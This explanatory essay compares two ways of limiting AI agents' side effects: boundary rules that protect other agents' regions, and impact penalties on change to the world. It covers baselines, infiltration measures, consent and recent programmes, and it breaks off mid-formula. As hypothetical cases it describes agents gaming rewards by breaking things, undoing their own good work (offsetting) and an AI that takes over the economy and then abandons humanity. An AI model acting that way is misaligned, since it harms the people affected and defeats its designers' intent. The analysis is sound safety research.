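# Protecting What Belongs to Other Agents or Penalizing Any Change to the World: Two Ways to Limit an AI Agent's Side Effects

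## Two ways to say what an agent must leave alone

An AI agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Reaching the goal usually changes things unrelated to it, and people may strongly object to some of those changes. Researchers have proposed two broad ways to limit them. A boundary rule is owner-based. It protects things because they belong to somebody, and forbids the agent only from intruding on regions that belong to other agents, such as their bodies, homes and computer files. An impact penalty is world-based. It lowers the agent's score in proportion to how far its actions change the world or close off future possibilities, regardless of who owns the part that changed.

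Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a village to a weather station behind a hill. It loses one point for every minute the trip takes, and at three places it can save a minute by breaking something. It can cut across a neighbour's porch and knock over a vase. It can fell a wild tree that blocks the trail on land nobody owns. It can break through a crystal, instead of walking around it, in a cave that no person will ever enter. Its instructions don't mention vases, trees or crystals, so each shortcut saves it a point and the robot will take all three.

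The plainest boundary rule, which covers only agents and what belongs to them, bars the robot from breaking the vase but allows it to fell the tree and shatter the crystal. An impact penalty can cover all three actions, but only if the robot's model of the world includes the vase, the tree and the crystal. A boundary rule might also protect the tree, which is alive and has bark that separates its inside from its outside much as skin does, so whoever writes the rule has to decide whose boundaries count. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, is a leading advocate of such rules. Chris Lakin's summary of his aims, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, puts humans first and adds plants and animals "to some degree".

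### States, side effects and baselines

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback. A state is a snapshot of the agent and its surroundings, including details such as where a robot stands and whether a vase is whole. An action is a move the agent can make in that state, and it leads, sometimes partly by chance, to the next state. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and designers train the agent towards the policy that collects the most total reward.

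Nobody can record the complete state of the world, so designers use a state description, a list of the features that distinguish one state from another in the model. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the choice of description can determine whether a room with a spinning fan counts as constant or constantly changing.

On the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has done much of the work on impact penalties, defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that the agent does not need in order to achieve its objective. If an agent crossing a room breaks a vase it could have walked around, breaking the vase is a side effect. By this test all three of the parcel robot's breakages are side effects, since a detour takes only a minute. If the tree had blocked the only route to the station, felling it would arguably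 have been part of the job. An impact penalty applies whether or not the felling is necessary, and the robot goes ahead if the reward for the delivery exceeds the penalty.

Measuring a change requires a baseline, which is a state to compare the present with. Amodei and colleagues observed that if the baseline is the starting state, which is the obvious choice, an agent penalized for distance from it will resist every change, including natural ones and those that other agents make. Krakovna and colleagues built a small test of this kind of interference, in which a conveyor belt carries a piece of sushi towards a person who is about to eat it. Eating the sushi rules out every future in which it still exists, so an agent rewarded for keeping possibilities open has a reason to push it off the belt before the person gets it.

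The usual remedy is to compare the outcome with an inaction baseline, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. The person would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent is not penalized for letting it happen. On AXRP, Krakovna credited this comparison to a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Ben Levinstein, though Amodei and colleagues had outlined it the year before. They also recognized that the baseline can be a poor one because doing nothing is not always passive. A robot that suddenly stops acting while holding a heavy box may do more damage than one that carries on.

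A change is reversible if the agent can restore the earlier state. Krakovna prefers to treat reversibility as a matter of degree, and uses a box-pushing puzzle to explain why. A box in a corner is stuck for good, while a box against a wall can still slide along it, so pushing the box into the corner is worse even if neither move lets the agent restore the exact starting position. If somebody can mend a broken vase, states with a whole vase are still reachable, but they take longer to reach than if the agent had walked around it. In the parcel robot's case, the vase is the easiest of the three things to replace, a tree takes decades to regrow, and nobody can remake the crystal. A penalty that accounts for irreversibility may therefore be smallest for breaking the vase, the only one of the three that a boundary rule protects.

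### Where each approach began

Amodei and colleagues posed the side-effects problem in the form that later work adopted, using the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage many other things, such as electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list them all in advance. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

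They also expected side effects to be bad on the whole, because the current state of the world already reflects, to some extent, what people want, so a random change is more likely to make it worse than better. This is a reason to protect the vase, which somebody chose and put on a porch. Protecting the crystal needs a different argument, since nobody arranged the cave.

One remedy on their list was to penalize change to the environment, or to give the agent a limited budget for it, and this line of work grew quickly. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic, Krakovna and colleagues turned the problem into a small test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), using a version of the box-pushing puzzle in which the shortest route to the goal leaves a box stuck in a corner. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalizes the agent for becoming less able, on average, to reach the various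 states of its world. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), a related but more general method, penalizes any change in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals.

The same list contains an early form of the rival approach. Amodei and colleagues wrote that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the costs that one party's actions impose on others. "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." They wanted an agent that understands the other agents around it, including humans, and does not harm their interests. Elsewhere in the paper, they noted that a cleaning robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray cellphone, because the phone probably belongs to someone. They did not propose a boundary rule, however, and an agent can harm others' interests without crossing a boundary. If the wild tree shades the neighbour's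 porch, felling it harms the neighbour even if the robot never enters the neighbour's land.

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch brought boundaries into the discussion in July 2022, when he began a series of posts on them. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, presented the boundary as a key concept missing from utility theory, the standard mathematical account of preference and choice. He briefly defines a boundary as the approximate causal separation of regions in physical or abstract space, a definition reproduced by Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*. Examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall and a national border. Critch warns that not every constraint or social norm is a boundary in this sense, and that a fence counts because it keeps most outside influences out. In October 2022, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he defined the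 idea mathematically as a limit on the flow of information between a living system and its environment.

Two months later Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, turned to impact penalties directly. It is hard to say when an AI system has done too much, and Critch proposed that "too much" will often mean violating the boundary of a living or life-supporting system. The examples include encroaching on a person's privacy, moving money out of a company without permission and destroying a beautiful park to build a road. The park is not an agent, but Critch counts it as having a boundary, so this version covers more than a strictly owner-based rule would. If the park supports life well enough to qualify, the wild tree's forest might too.

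Both approaches try to make AI safer without specifying all of human values. Krakovna described work on side effects as a minimal kind of alignment, because human values are complicated and hard to specify, but a general preference for low impact might still keep an AI system from catastrophes such as turning the Earth into paperclips. Dalrymple makes a similar case for defending the boundaries of sentient beings, as a target far less ambitious than "human values". Their proponents disagree about whether preferences can be left out entirely. Critch regards boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, since an outside observer can often detect them by measuring how much information passes between regions. Krakovna doubts that an impact measure can be useful without some information about what people want, and expects that information to enter through the state description or the weights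 on different possibilities.

### Two meanings of "agent-relative"

Discussions of these rules sometimes call owner-based protection "agent-relative" and world-based penalties "agent-neutral". The "agent" in these labels is the one whose region the rule protects, whereas for the moral philosophers who coined the terms, it is the person who acts.

Thomas Nagel distinguished agent-relative from agent-neutral reasons in 1970 under other names. Derek Parfit introduced the current terms in 1984, and Nagel then adopted them. Michael Ridge recounts this history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* and explains the distinction with a phone call. Suppose I have a reason to call a friend. If the reason is that the call would make someone happy, it is agent-neutral, and calling a stranger would do as well if it produced as much happiness. If the reason is that the call would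 make my friend happy, it is agent-relative, because any general statement of it must refer back to the person who has it. In this sense, egoism is an agent-relative theory and utilitarianism is an agent-neutral one.

The distinction matters most for prohibitions. Robert Nozick held in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are side constraints, or limits on what a person may do in pursuit of any aim, however good. Eric Mack sets out the standard case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*. W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can prevent it only by killing B. On Nozick's view, A may not kill B. Critics find this paradoxical, since if killing is bad, one killing ought to be better than three. Nozick answered that there are only separate people, with no larger social being whose gains and losses could be added up, and that killing B uses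 B for the benefit of the others. He called the opposing view, that one should minimize the total of rights violations, a "utilitarianism of rights".

Suppose the robot is in A's place. A vandal is about to smash three vases on three porches, and the robot can stop the vandal only by throwing a vase that belongs to a fourth neighbour. A boundary rule in the form of a side constraint forbids the throw. An impact penalty with an inaction baseline gives the robot no reason to make it either. The three vases would have been smashed if the robot had done nothing, so the robot incurs no penalty for their loss, but it would incur one for breaking the fourth. Both rules judge the robot by what it does itself, so both are agent-relative in the philosophers' sense, even though the penalty is labelled neutral in the AI discussion.

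A small change of wording can make either one neutral. Dalrymple has proposed a "night watchman" AI that would protect its citizens' boundaries against everyone. The name is the philosophers' term for the minimal state that Nozick defended. The AI's utility function, which *boundaries for formalizing an mvp morality* reproduces, depends only on how badly the worst-treated citizen fares. The watchman would therefore be indifferent between three victims with one broken vase each and one victim with one broken vase. It would have a reason to throw the fourth vase to save the other three if those all stood on one porch. A rule to minimize the number of crossings, whoever commits them, would favour the throw in both cases. Lakin was uneasy about this sort of rule and remarked in the discussion under *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* that minimizing net violations "gets really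 close to utilitarianism".

The choice of baseline can make an impact penalty neutral, so that it applies no matter who causes a change. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty covers the vases the vandal breaks as well as those the robot breaks, which gives the robot a reason to step in.

Ridge adds a complication with the principle that an action's being a violent assault is a reason not to do it. This principle is agent-neutral in form, because it makes no special reference to the person acting, but it gives nobody a reason to reduce the number of assaults that other people commit. A boundary rule can take the same form. Most philosophers would still call it agent-relative, a classification that Ridge describes as close to orthodoxy for such restrictions. Someone writing the rule is safer asking directly whose boundary crossings count.

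Another distinction in ethics is closer to the one in the AI discussion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), Larry Alexander and Michael Moore separate agent-centered theories, which start from each person's responsibility for their own conduct, from victim-centered or patient-centered theories, which start from the claims of whoever is acted on. A boundary rule resembles the victim-centered kind because it is based on the neighbour's claim to the porch and the vase, whereas an impact penalty doesn't refer to a victim.

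Boundary rules and impact penalties also differ in that a rule forbids an action, while a penalty lowers the agent's score for taking it. Nozick, who described rights as moral boundaries that actions can cross, also considered permitting some crossings without the owner's consent if the person who crosses pays full compensation. A designer could likewise penalize a robot for each crossing instead of forbidding it, but lowering the robot's score would not compensate a neighbour whose vase it broke.

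## Writing a rule that protects other agents' regions

A program can't check an instruction as vague as "stay out of other people's regions". To make it precise, a designer has to find the agents in the model of the world, draw a boundary around each one, and decide what counts as a crossing and when consent makes one acceptable. Critch has supplied most of the mathematics, and Dalrymple, Lakin and others have argued about what it leaves out.

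### Interior, boundary and environment

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* starts from living systems instead of agents, because many living things are not very agent-like even if they have preferences. Critch defines a living system as a part of the world with an interior and a boundary around it. Some features of the boundary carry influence outward, and others carry it inward. The boundary and interior together make decisions that keep the system going as a living system. A sealed jar is not a living system because, although the outside barely affects its interior, it does nothing to keep itself sealed.

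Critch then divides the complete state of the world at each time t into four parts. For the neighbour whose porch the parcel robot wants to cross, they are roughly these:

- the interior Vₜ, which Critch calls the viscera, such as organs and thoughts;
- the active boundary Aₜ, which the interior mainly controls, such as the voice and the movements of the hands;
- the passive boundary Pₜ, which the environment mainly controls, such as the light on the retina and the pressure on the eardrum;
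- the environment Eₜ, which is everything else, including the robot.

If the boundary were perfect, the environment could affect the neighbour's interior only through the passive boundary, and the interior could affect the environment only through the active boundary. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks with conditional mutual information. Mut(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Critch calls the inward leak infiltration and the outward leak exfiltration:

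Infil(φ) := Aggₜ Mutᵩ((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ))

Exfil(φ) := Aggₜ Mutᵩ((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ))

Here φ is a probability distribution over possible histories of the world. Agg combines the values for all the time steps into one number, for example by averaging them or taking the largest. Infiltration is what the environment reveals about the neighbour's next interior state and actions, beyond what the neighbour's present interior, actions and perceptions already reveal.

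Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin out of the neighbour's sight, so that at time t only the environment contains the result. The robot then uses the neighbour's brain implant to write the result directly into the neighbour's memory at time t+1. Someone who knew everything about the neighbour at time t, but nothing about the environment, could not guess the new memory better than by chance. Knowing the environment as well would let them predict it exactly, so the infiltration at this step is 1 bit.

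Now suppose the robot calls the result out. The sound reaches the neighbour's eardrum at time t+1 and the memory forms at time t+2. During the first step, the neighbour's interior doesn't yet depend on the coin, so infiltration is 0. During the second step, the interior comes to depend on the coin, but the eardrum already carries the result and the environment provides no further information, so infiltration is again 0. The neighbour ends up with the same memory either way, but by a different route.

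Exfiltration works the same way in reverse. A scanner that reads a one-bit secret out of the neighbour's brain causes 1 bit of exfiltration, but a neighbour who tells the secret causes none. Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* equates low exfiltration with privacy and the absence of mind-reading.

A rule against single intrusions needs Agg to take the largest value, because the implant then scores 1 bit, whereas averaging over a thousand otherwise clean steps reduces its score to 0.001. Bits also don't measure harm. If the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to stab the neighbour, the toss adds at most 1 bit, no more than the harmless memory did. If the robot stabs the neighbour in every history that φ allows, the stabbing adds nothing, because the outcome was never uncertain.

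Infiltration also includes the effects of everything else outside the neighbour, including the weather and other people. A rule for the robot therefore has to isolate the robot's contribution, for example by comparing infiltration under the robot's policy with infiltration if the robot did nothing. The rule could then permit only policies that keep the difference below a small threshold for every protected person.

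Dalrymple's plan for safe AI uses boundary violations in a similar way. The excerpts in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* describe a set of features of the future that people can understand, and a catastrophe is unlikely if all of them stay near zero. Dalrymple would keep a very capable AI in a box and release only its plans for bounded tasks, after checking that they meet safety criteria. One criterion is that they leave the natural boundaries of humans intact. Lakin set this out in *Boundaries for formalizing a bare-bones morality*, which Dalrymple called a fine picture of his "current best hope".

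### Finding a boundary that moves

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside in a model, so that once the blanket's values are known, neither side gives any further information about the other. Critch describes a boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket", directed because it has separate channels for perception and action. The neuroscientist Karl Friston had already used Markov blankets to distinguish living things from their surroundings. In *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues objected that researchers in this literature confuse a tool for statistical inference with the physical edge of an agent.

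The AI safety researcher Abram Demski raised a more specific problem for rule-writers in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), crediting the argument to Sam Eisenstat. In a model with a variable for each place at each moment, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of those variables. It can surround a rock or an object on a known course, but a person who may turn left or right depending on what they see will be in different places in different histories. Any fixed set will then either miss the person in some histories or include a good deal that isn't the person. The modeller could add a variable for "this person, wherever they are", but doing so requires having already found the agent, so the blanket is no longer needed to find it.

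The researcher John Wentworth replied that a blanket can be any quantity that makes the two sides independent, not only a set of places. Demski gave the example of the temperature and light at the surface of the skin, wherever the skin is. Demski accepted the point and added a note to the post withdrawing the assumption behind the argument. Wentworth agreed that the simplest version of the idea lacks something about where the agent is. Demski still doubted that quantities not tied to fixed places would have the causal properties Critch needs to tell inputs from outputs.

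As another commenter noted, Critch's boundary is a function of the whole state of the world, so it can already move with the skin. But a designer or a perception system has to supply that function, and the formulas evaluate the boundary they are given. If a robot mistakes the neighbour for a coat rack, it will calculate infiltration for a coat rack instead of a person. The formulas also don't represent what the robot is trying to do. In *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski told Lakin that he would like a mathematical definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary" and knew of no framework that provides one.

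### Prediction error as the test of a crossing

Dalrymple instead places the boundary in a simplified causal model of the world, and it need not correspond to a region of physical space. The model predicts what a person will do and what will happen to them, assuming that outside influences arrive only through the usual channels. An action counts as a crossing if it makes this model's predictions worse compared with those of the best model that has the same variables but lets influences cross the boundary anywhere.

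If the modeller scores predictions by their logarithmic error and refits the model to the histories in φ, the gap between the two models is exactly Critch's infiltration. The measures differ if the model stays fixed as a description of ordinary life, which is how Dalrymple's examples seem to use it. Suppose the model gives a sudden stab wound a chance of 1 in 1,000, and the robot stabs the neighbour in every history. Infiltration is 0, but the fixed model's error is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A designer who wants the rule to cover predictable attacks should therefore keep the model fixed.

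A commenter on Lakin's post asked what "piercing" means in seven cases, and Dalrymple answered each one.

| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? | Dalrymple's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking, which distracts someone | Probably not | Speech uses the senses in the normal way; a sound that causes damage would count |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | Safety needs separate goals for such necessities |
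| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help is not an impact |
| Enclosing an occupied house in concrete | Probably | The model expects people to be able to walk out into nearby streets |
| Giving someone food they would have bought | Probably not | The person can still turn it down |
| Offering a bad trade to someone who will accept because of an ad they just saw | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency that nobody has corrupted |
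| Showing them the ad | Maybe | It depends on whether the ad works like ordinary persuasion |

The answer on concrete is weaker for a person who is already in effect a prisoner, because more concrete adds no prediction error. The test therefore protects people less once somebody else has confined them. Dalrymple called advertising a weak point of the concept, because the ads everyone is used to are "already pretty bad" and the model treats them as normal. He suggested adding criteria against psychological harm. One option was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all, and to have supervisory AIs of about human level reject any action that amounts to a message. Another commenter thought this politically hopeless, since governments and advertisers already use such systems to influence people.

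Lakin gave a looser answer to the same questions. He preferred to ask who is best placed to prevent the outcome, rather than treat piercing a boundary as necessarily objective. If talk distracts you, you should usually become less distractible, but if someone blows an airhorn in your ear, society blames the person with the airhorn. He also warned against letting agents announce their own boundaries, because "you can get mugged too easily". A rule that accepted every claim would let anyone stop the robot by declaring the whole village part of themselves.

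### Writing in consent

A surgeon who removes a tumour cuts through the patient's skin, and any of the measures above would detect the cut. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple uses this case to show that a rule can't rely on boundaries alone. An overzealous protector would stop the surgery, and the patient could do nothing about it. He hoped that Critch's idea of "boundary protocols", procedures by which agents open their boundaries to each other, would solve the problem, but in February 2024 he did not see how to work out the mathematics.

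*«Boundaries», Part 3a* sketches a way to tell whether one agent has violated another's boundary. Critch describes a living system's behaviour by a decision rule, a function that takes the present interior, actions and perceptions and gives probabilities for the next interior and actions. In one example, two single-celled organisms called Alex and Bailey open their membranes to exchange DNA. Information crosses both boundaries, but Alex has not violated Bailey's boundary if Alex's actions let Bailey's decision rule keep operating and that rule is what opens Bailey's membrane. Likewise, a patient who listens to the surgeon and agrees is still acting on their own decision rule, unlike a patient whom the surgeon drugged into agreeing.

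The sketch has trouble with viruses because a cell usually lets them in, as it does nutrients. A commenter on Lakin's post asked how to distinguish the two without mentioning preferences. Critch's definition suggests one reply: the cell goes on making decisions for its own survival after it takes in a nutrient, whereas a virus uses the cell's machinery to copy itself. But a rule that accepts consent only when the system survives will refuse a dying person's request for euthanasia, which a commenter raised in the discussion with Dalrymple. To allow euthanasia, the designer has to count the decision itself as enough, and then needs another way to deal with viruses.

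Consent is also limited to a purpose and to certain means of achieving it. In Critch's example, you let an electrician in to repair your thermostat. The electrician may not sneak back to unplug your heater, even if that would prevent electrical faults, and may not use the thermostat to email your mother from your account, even to ask her to bring wire cutters. A consent clause for the parcel robot should therefore record both the purpose and the means, so that permission to cross a neighbour's porch to deliver a parcel doesn't also let the robot cross it to save a minute on the way to the weather station.

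Software makes this easier because an owner can grant access to one file and nothing else. In the object-capability model of computer security, a process can read or change a resource only if it holds the right permission, and cryptography can enforce the limit.

### Whose boundaries count

Critch's definition applies to any system that keeps itself going, and Lakin's first example is a bacterium. A rule that protected every such system equally would forbid antibiotics, so a designer has to choose which ones to protect. Critch's list ranges from a cell to a nation and includes a company's accounts and a park, while Lakin and Dalrymple start with humans and might go as far as nations and institutions.

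If the rule covers only people's bodies and minds, the parcel robot may smash the vase on the porch, just as it may fell the tree. Protecting the vase requires boundaries around property, which Lakin thinks designers may be able to formalize. Protecting "only what belongs to agents" is therefore one of several readings of a boundary rule, and it covers the vase only if the designer has defined belonging to include property.

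Groups make the choice harder. A commenter on Lakin's post argued that a family or a friendship acts as an agent and so has its own boundary. Lakin replied that people don't value most of the boundaries one could draw, and the commenter concluded that boundaries must be weighted somehow. In the discussion with Dalrymple, another commenter noted that law and custom draw the boundaries of property and municipalities, and that these vary from place to place. An AI could follow the boundaries that local law already protects, which would make it easier to deploy. The same commenter asked when a foetus gets its own boundary, and how much of a toxin one may give a person before crossing theirs.

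This limits Critch's hope that boundaries are more basic than preferences. An observer can measure how much information crosses a skin or a fence and still not know whether a bacterium's membrane deserves protection, or how much a park matters compared with a road. Somebody has to answer those questions from their own values, even if the questions are fewer and simpler than those in a full theory of human values.

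### Harm without any crossing

A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* imagined an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run civilisation themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines. Humanity dies out because it can't feed itself. In the commenter's view, the AI has committed an evil betrayal while respecting everyone's boundaries.

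Lakin replied that a promise changes what belongs to whom. If Alice promises Bob something, Bob plans around it, and Alice has in effect given him a piece of herself. If she then breaks the promise in a way the agreement didn't allow, she has stolen from him. By the same reasoning, an AI that agreed to support people and then broke the agreement would also be a thief. This argument applies only if the AI agreed to something. An AI that offered free services from day to day and let people grow dependent on them would have broken no promise by withdrawing them. Lakin's reply also makes the boundary much wider than a skin or a fence, because the rule would have to cover every expectation that a promise creates.

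Dalrymple's test doesn't condemn the AI when applied at the moment the AI stops, because failing to help is not an impact. Stopping changes nothing compared with the AI doing nothing from that day on, but the AI has caused all the deaths compared with a world in which it never took over the economy and people kept their farms and skills. So a boundary rule needs a baseline just as an impact penalty does, and the baseline has to predate the takeover for the rule to condemn this AI.

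Another commenter described a way to hurt a person, Steve, without affecting anything inside his boundary. Bob, who knows Steve well, creates minds that Steve would care about, makes them suffer and never tells Steve. Nothing that Steve does or experiences changes, so infiltration is zero. A designer could forbid this trick, but the commenter argued that a clever AI that wanted to hurt Steve would find others that no human had thought of. The commenter advised choosing the AI's goals so that it never wants to hurt Steve, but granted that boundary rules may be useful against less determined threats.

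Extending Steve's boundary over whatever he cares about, as someone else in the discussion proposed, would make boundaries overlap. If one neighbour wants the wild tree felled for the view and another loves its shade, the tree is inside both their boundaries, and the robot can't use the rule to decide between them. Lakin accepts that safety requires more than intact boundaries. He describes them as a bare minimum, under which people stay safe and keep control of what is inside their own boundaries but may get nothing good from the world outside.

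### The work in 2025 and 2026

Work on boundaries as a safety method slowed after 2024. Lakin had raised money for workshops and a small seed fund through the funding site Manifund, where the last recorded grant was $4,100 in September 2024. By December 2026, the newest post in his collection, *Boundaries (membranes) for AI safety*, was about two years old.

Dalrymple had the most resources to build such a rule because he headed Safeguarded AI, a programme worth roughly £50 million at the British research funding agency ARIA. In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to pay for specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so quickly that many of the capabilities he needed would soon arrive anyway. The programme turned to building a general toolkit for mathematical proofs about software, hardware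 and systems of many agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a proof of correctness, since a firewall is a boundary that is much easier to specify than a person's skin or mind.

Dalrymple announced his departure from ARIA in April 2026. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he called himself "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys" before he turned to an approach based on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* reports that he is increasingly hopeful that some existing AI systems are already aligned enough to work with. He was the boundary rule's leading advocate and has moved on to other methods without completing it, though this doesn't refute the rule.

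*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) uses related mathematics. It defines a "boundaried Markov process", which applies ideas like the Markov blanket to an agent that is itself a computation inside a larger one.

In working products, people set the boundaries by hand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed how people control language-model agents. It found sixteen commercial or other production systems, six plugins and four academic designs that let a person define which tools, files, networks or computing environments the agent may access. Some products take lists of allowed and forbidden commands, and others offer a few ready-made modes. OpenAI's Codex, for example, has one mode that lets the agent write in its workspace and another called "danger-full-access".

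These settings define where the agent may go, not what belongs to others. Closing off a folder protects every file in it, even those nobody owns, and opening one also exposes any files that belong to a colleague.

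## Writing a penalty on change to the world

The designer of an impact penalty doesn't have to decide whose boundaries count, but does have to choose a baseline, a measure of how far the world has departed from it, and a weight that turns the departure into lost reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treated the baseline and the measure as separate parts that a designer can mix freely. At each time step t, their agent receives

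r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The first term is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. In the second term, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β is the weight, which other papers write as λ or μ.

Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible actions. A robot that may never make its starting state unreachable can't make an omelette, because it can't unbreak the eggs. With a well-chosen β, the reward for making the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the reward for saving a few seconds by walking through a vase doesn't exceed the penalty for breaking it.

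### Choosing a baseline

A starting-state baseline needs only a snapshot of the village from the morning the parcel robot set out, but it gives the robot a reason to resist changes it didn't cause. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, point out that even the moving hands of a clock would count as a change.

The inaction baseline avoids this, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes it as a common choice. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, took inaction to mean that the AI never turned on. To give that event a definite probability, they imagined sending the start signal through a wire in an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They would also keep the AI in a sealed box, so that people can't react just to the fact that it is running. Later researchers mostly assume a "no-op",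 an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. The baseline is then the state that would have resulted if the agent had taken only no-ops from the beginning.

The inaction baseline can give an agent a reason to undo its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues describe a vase on a conveyor belt that will fall off the end and break, and an agent that earns a reward for taking it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so once the agent has rescued it, the world differs from the baseline at every later step and the agent keeps losing points. The agent's best plan is to take the vase off, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt. They call this offsetting.

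Turner and colleagues removed the incentive with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is penalized for rescuing the vase only once, when it earns the reward. From then on, doing nothing leaves the vase safely where it is, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

Comparing one step at a time misses effects that arrive later. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step after the drop, and by the time it hits the ground, breaking has become the default outcome. The remedy is to simulate two futures in which the agent does nothing, one starting from the actual state and the other from the baseline state, and to base the penalty on a comparison of the two. These simulations are called inaction rollouts. They require a model that can predict the future, and the assumption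 of inaction can distort the result. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) observed in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent that jumps can't plan its landing in such a rollout, because the simulation has it do nothing after take-off.

Rollouts don't repair every case either. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to leave a house to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With rollouts, the agent incurs a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase would break if it did nothing, so the penalty gives it no reason to turn round and close the door. The paper recommends going back to a baseline that runs from the start, in which the agent never opened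 the door.

That brings back the incentive to offset. Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting can be good or bad. People want the agent to close the door, which undoes a step it took to do the task, but not to put the vase back on the belt, which undoes the point of the task. The researchers suggested using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to tell the two apart, and forbidding the agent to interfere with anything that follows from reaching the goal. This would work for tasks with a definite goal state, and they left tasks that give reward gradually as an open problem.

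Doing nothing can be dangerous, as Amodei and colleagues illustrated with the robot holding a heavy box, and using it as the baseline can also hide side effects from the penalty. If an agent driving a car on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee inside would spill. The agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline for driving, but Krakovna and colleagues saw no way to define such a default for every task.

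Small causes can also have large effects that nobody could foresee. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. If the penalty compares the actual history with a single alternative history, the AI appears to have decided the election. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare probabilities. Nobody could have predicted the effect of the apricots, so each candidate's chance of winning is about the same whether or not the AI is on. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no working penalty built this way.

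### Distance between described worlds

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted their measure to describe the state of the world with millions or billions of variables. These might include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night sky at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The variables don't have to matter in themselves, because the hope is that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. The designer has to leave out variables that depend directly on whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use.

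Write X for the event that the AI turns on, ¬X for the event that it doesn't, and V_w for the list of values that the variables take in a possible world w. The penalty is

R = max_w | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

R is the largest gap, across all possible lists of values, between a list's probability with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. The formula therefore penalizes a difference between two forecasts, each of which assigns probabilities to many possible worlds. Later authors often summarize this less exactly as penalizing change in the features of the state.

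The largest gap shrinks as the description grows. Suppose the description records whether the wild tree is standing and the results of 30 fair coin tosses. If the robot stays off, the tree is certain to stand, and each of the roughly one billion possible descriptions with a standing tree has a probability of about one in a billion. If the robot is certain to fell the tree, those probabilities all drop to zero. The largest gap is about one in a billion, even though the effect is certain. Adding up all the gaps and halving the total gives 1, so a designer would do better to use the sum than the largest gap. Armstrong and Levinstein allowed for "softer" versions of the maximum but did not work one out.

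Even with the sum, the measure does not depend on whether anyone can reverse a change. Moving a vase to another shelf and smashing it both replace one list of values with another, so if the forecasts are certain, each counts as 1.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues built reversibility into the measure by asking which states the agent can still get to. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

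R(x; y) = max_π E[ γᵣ^N ]

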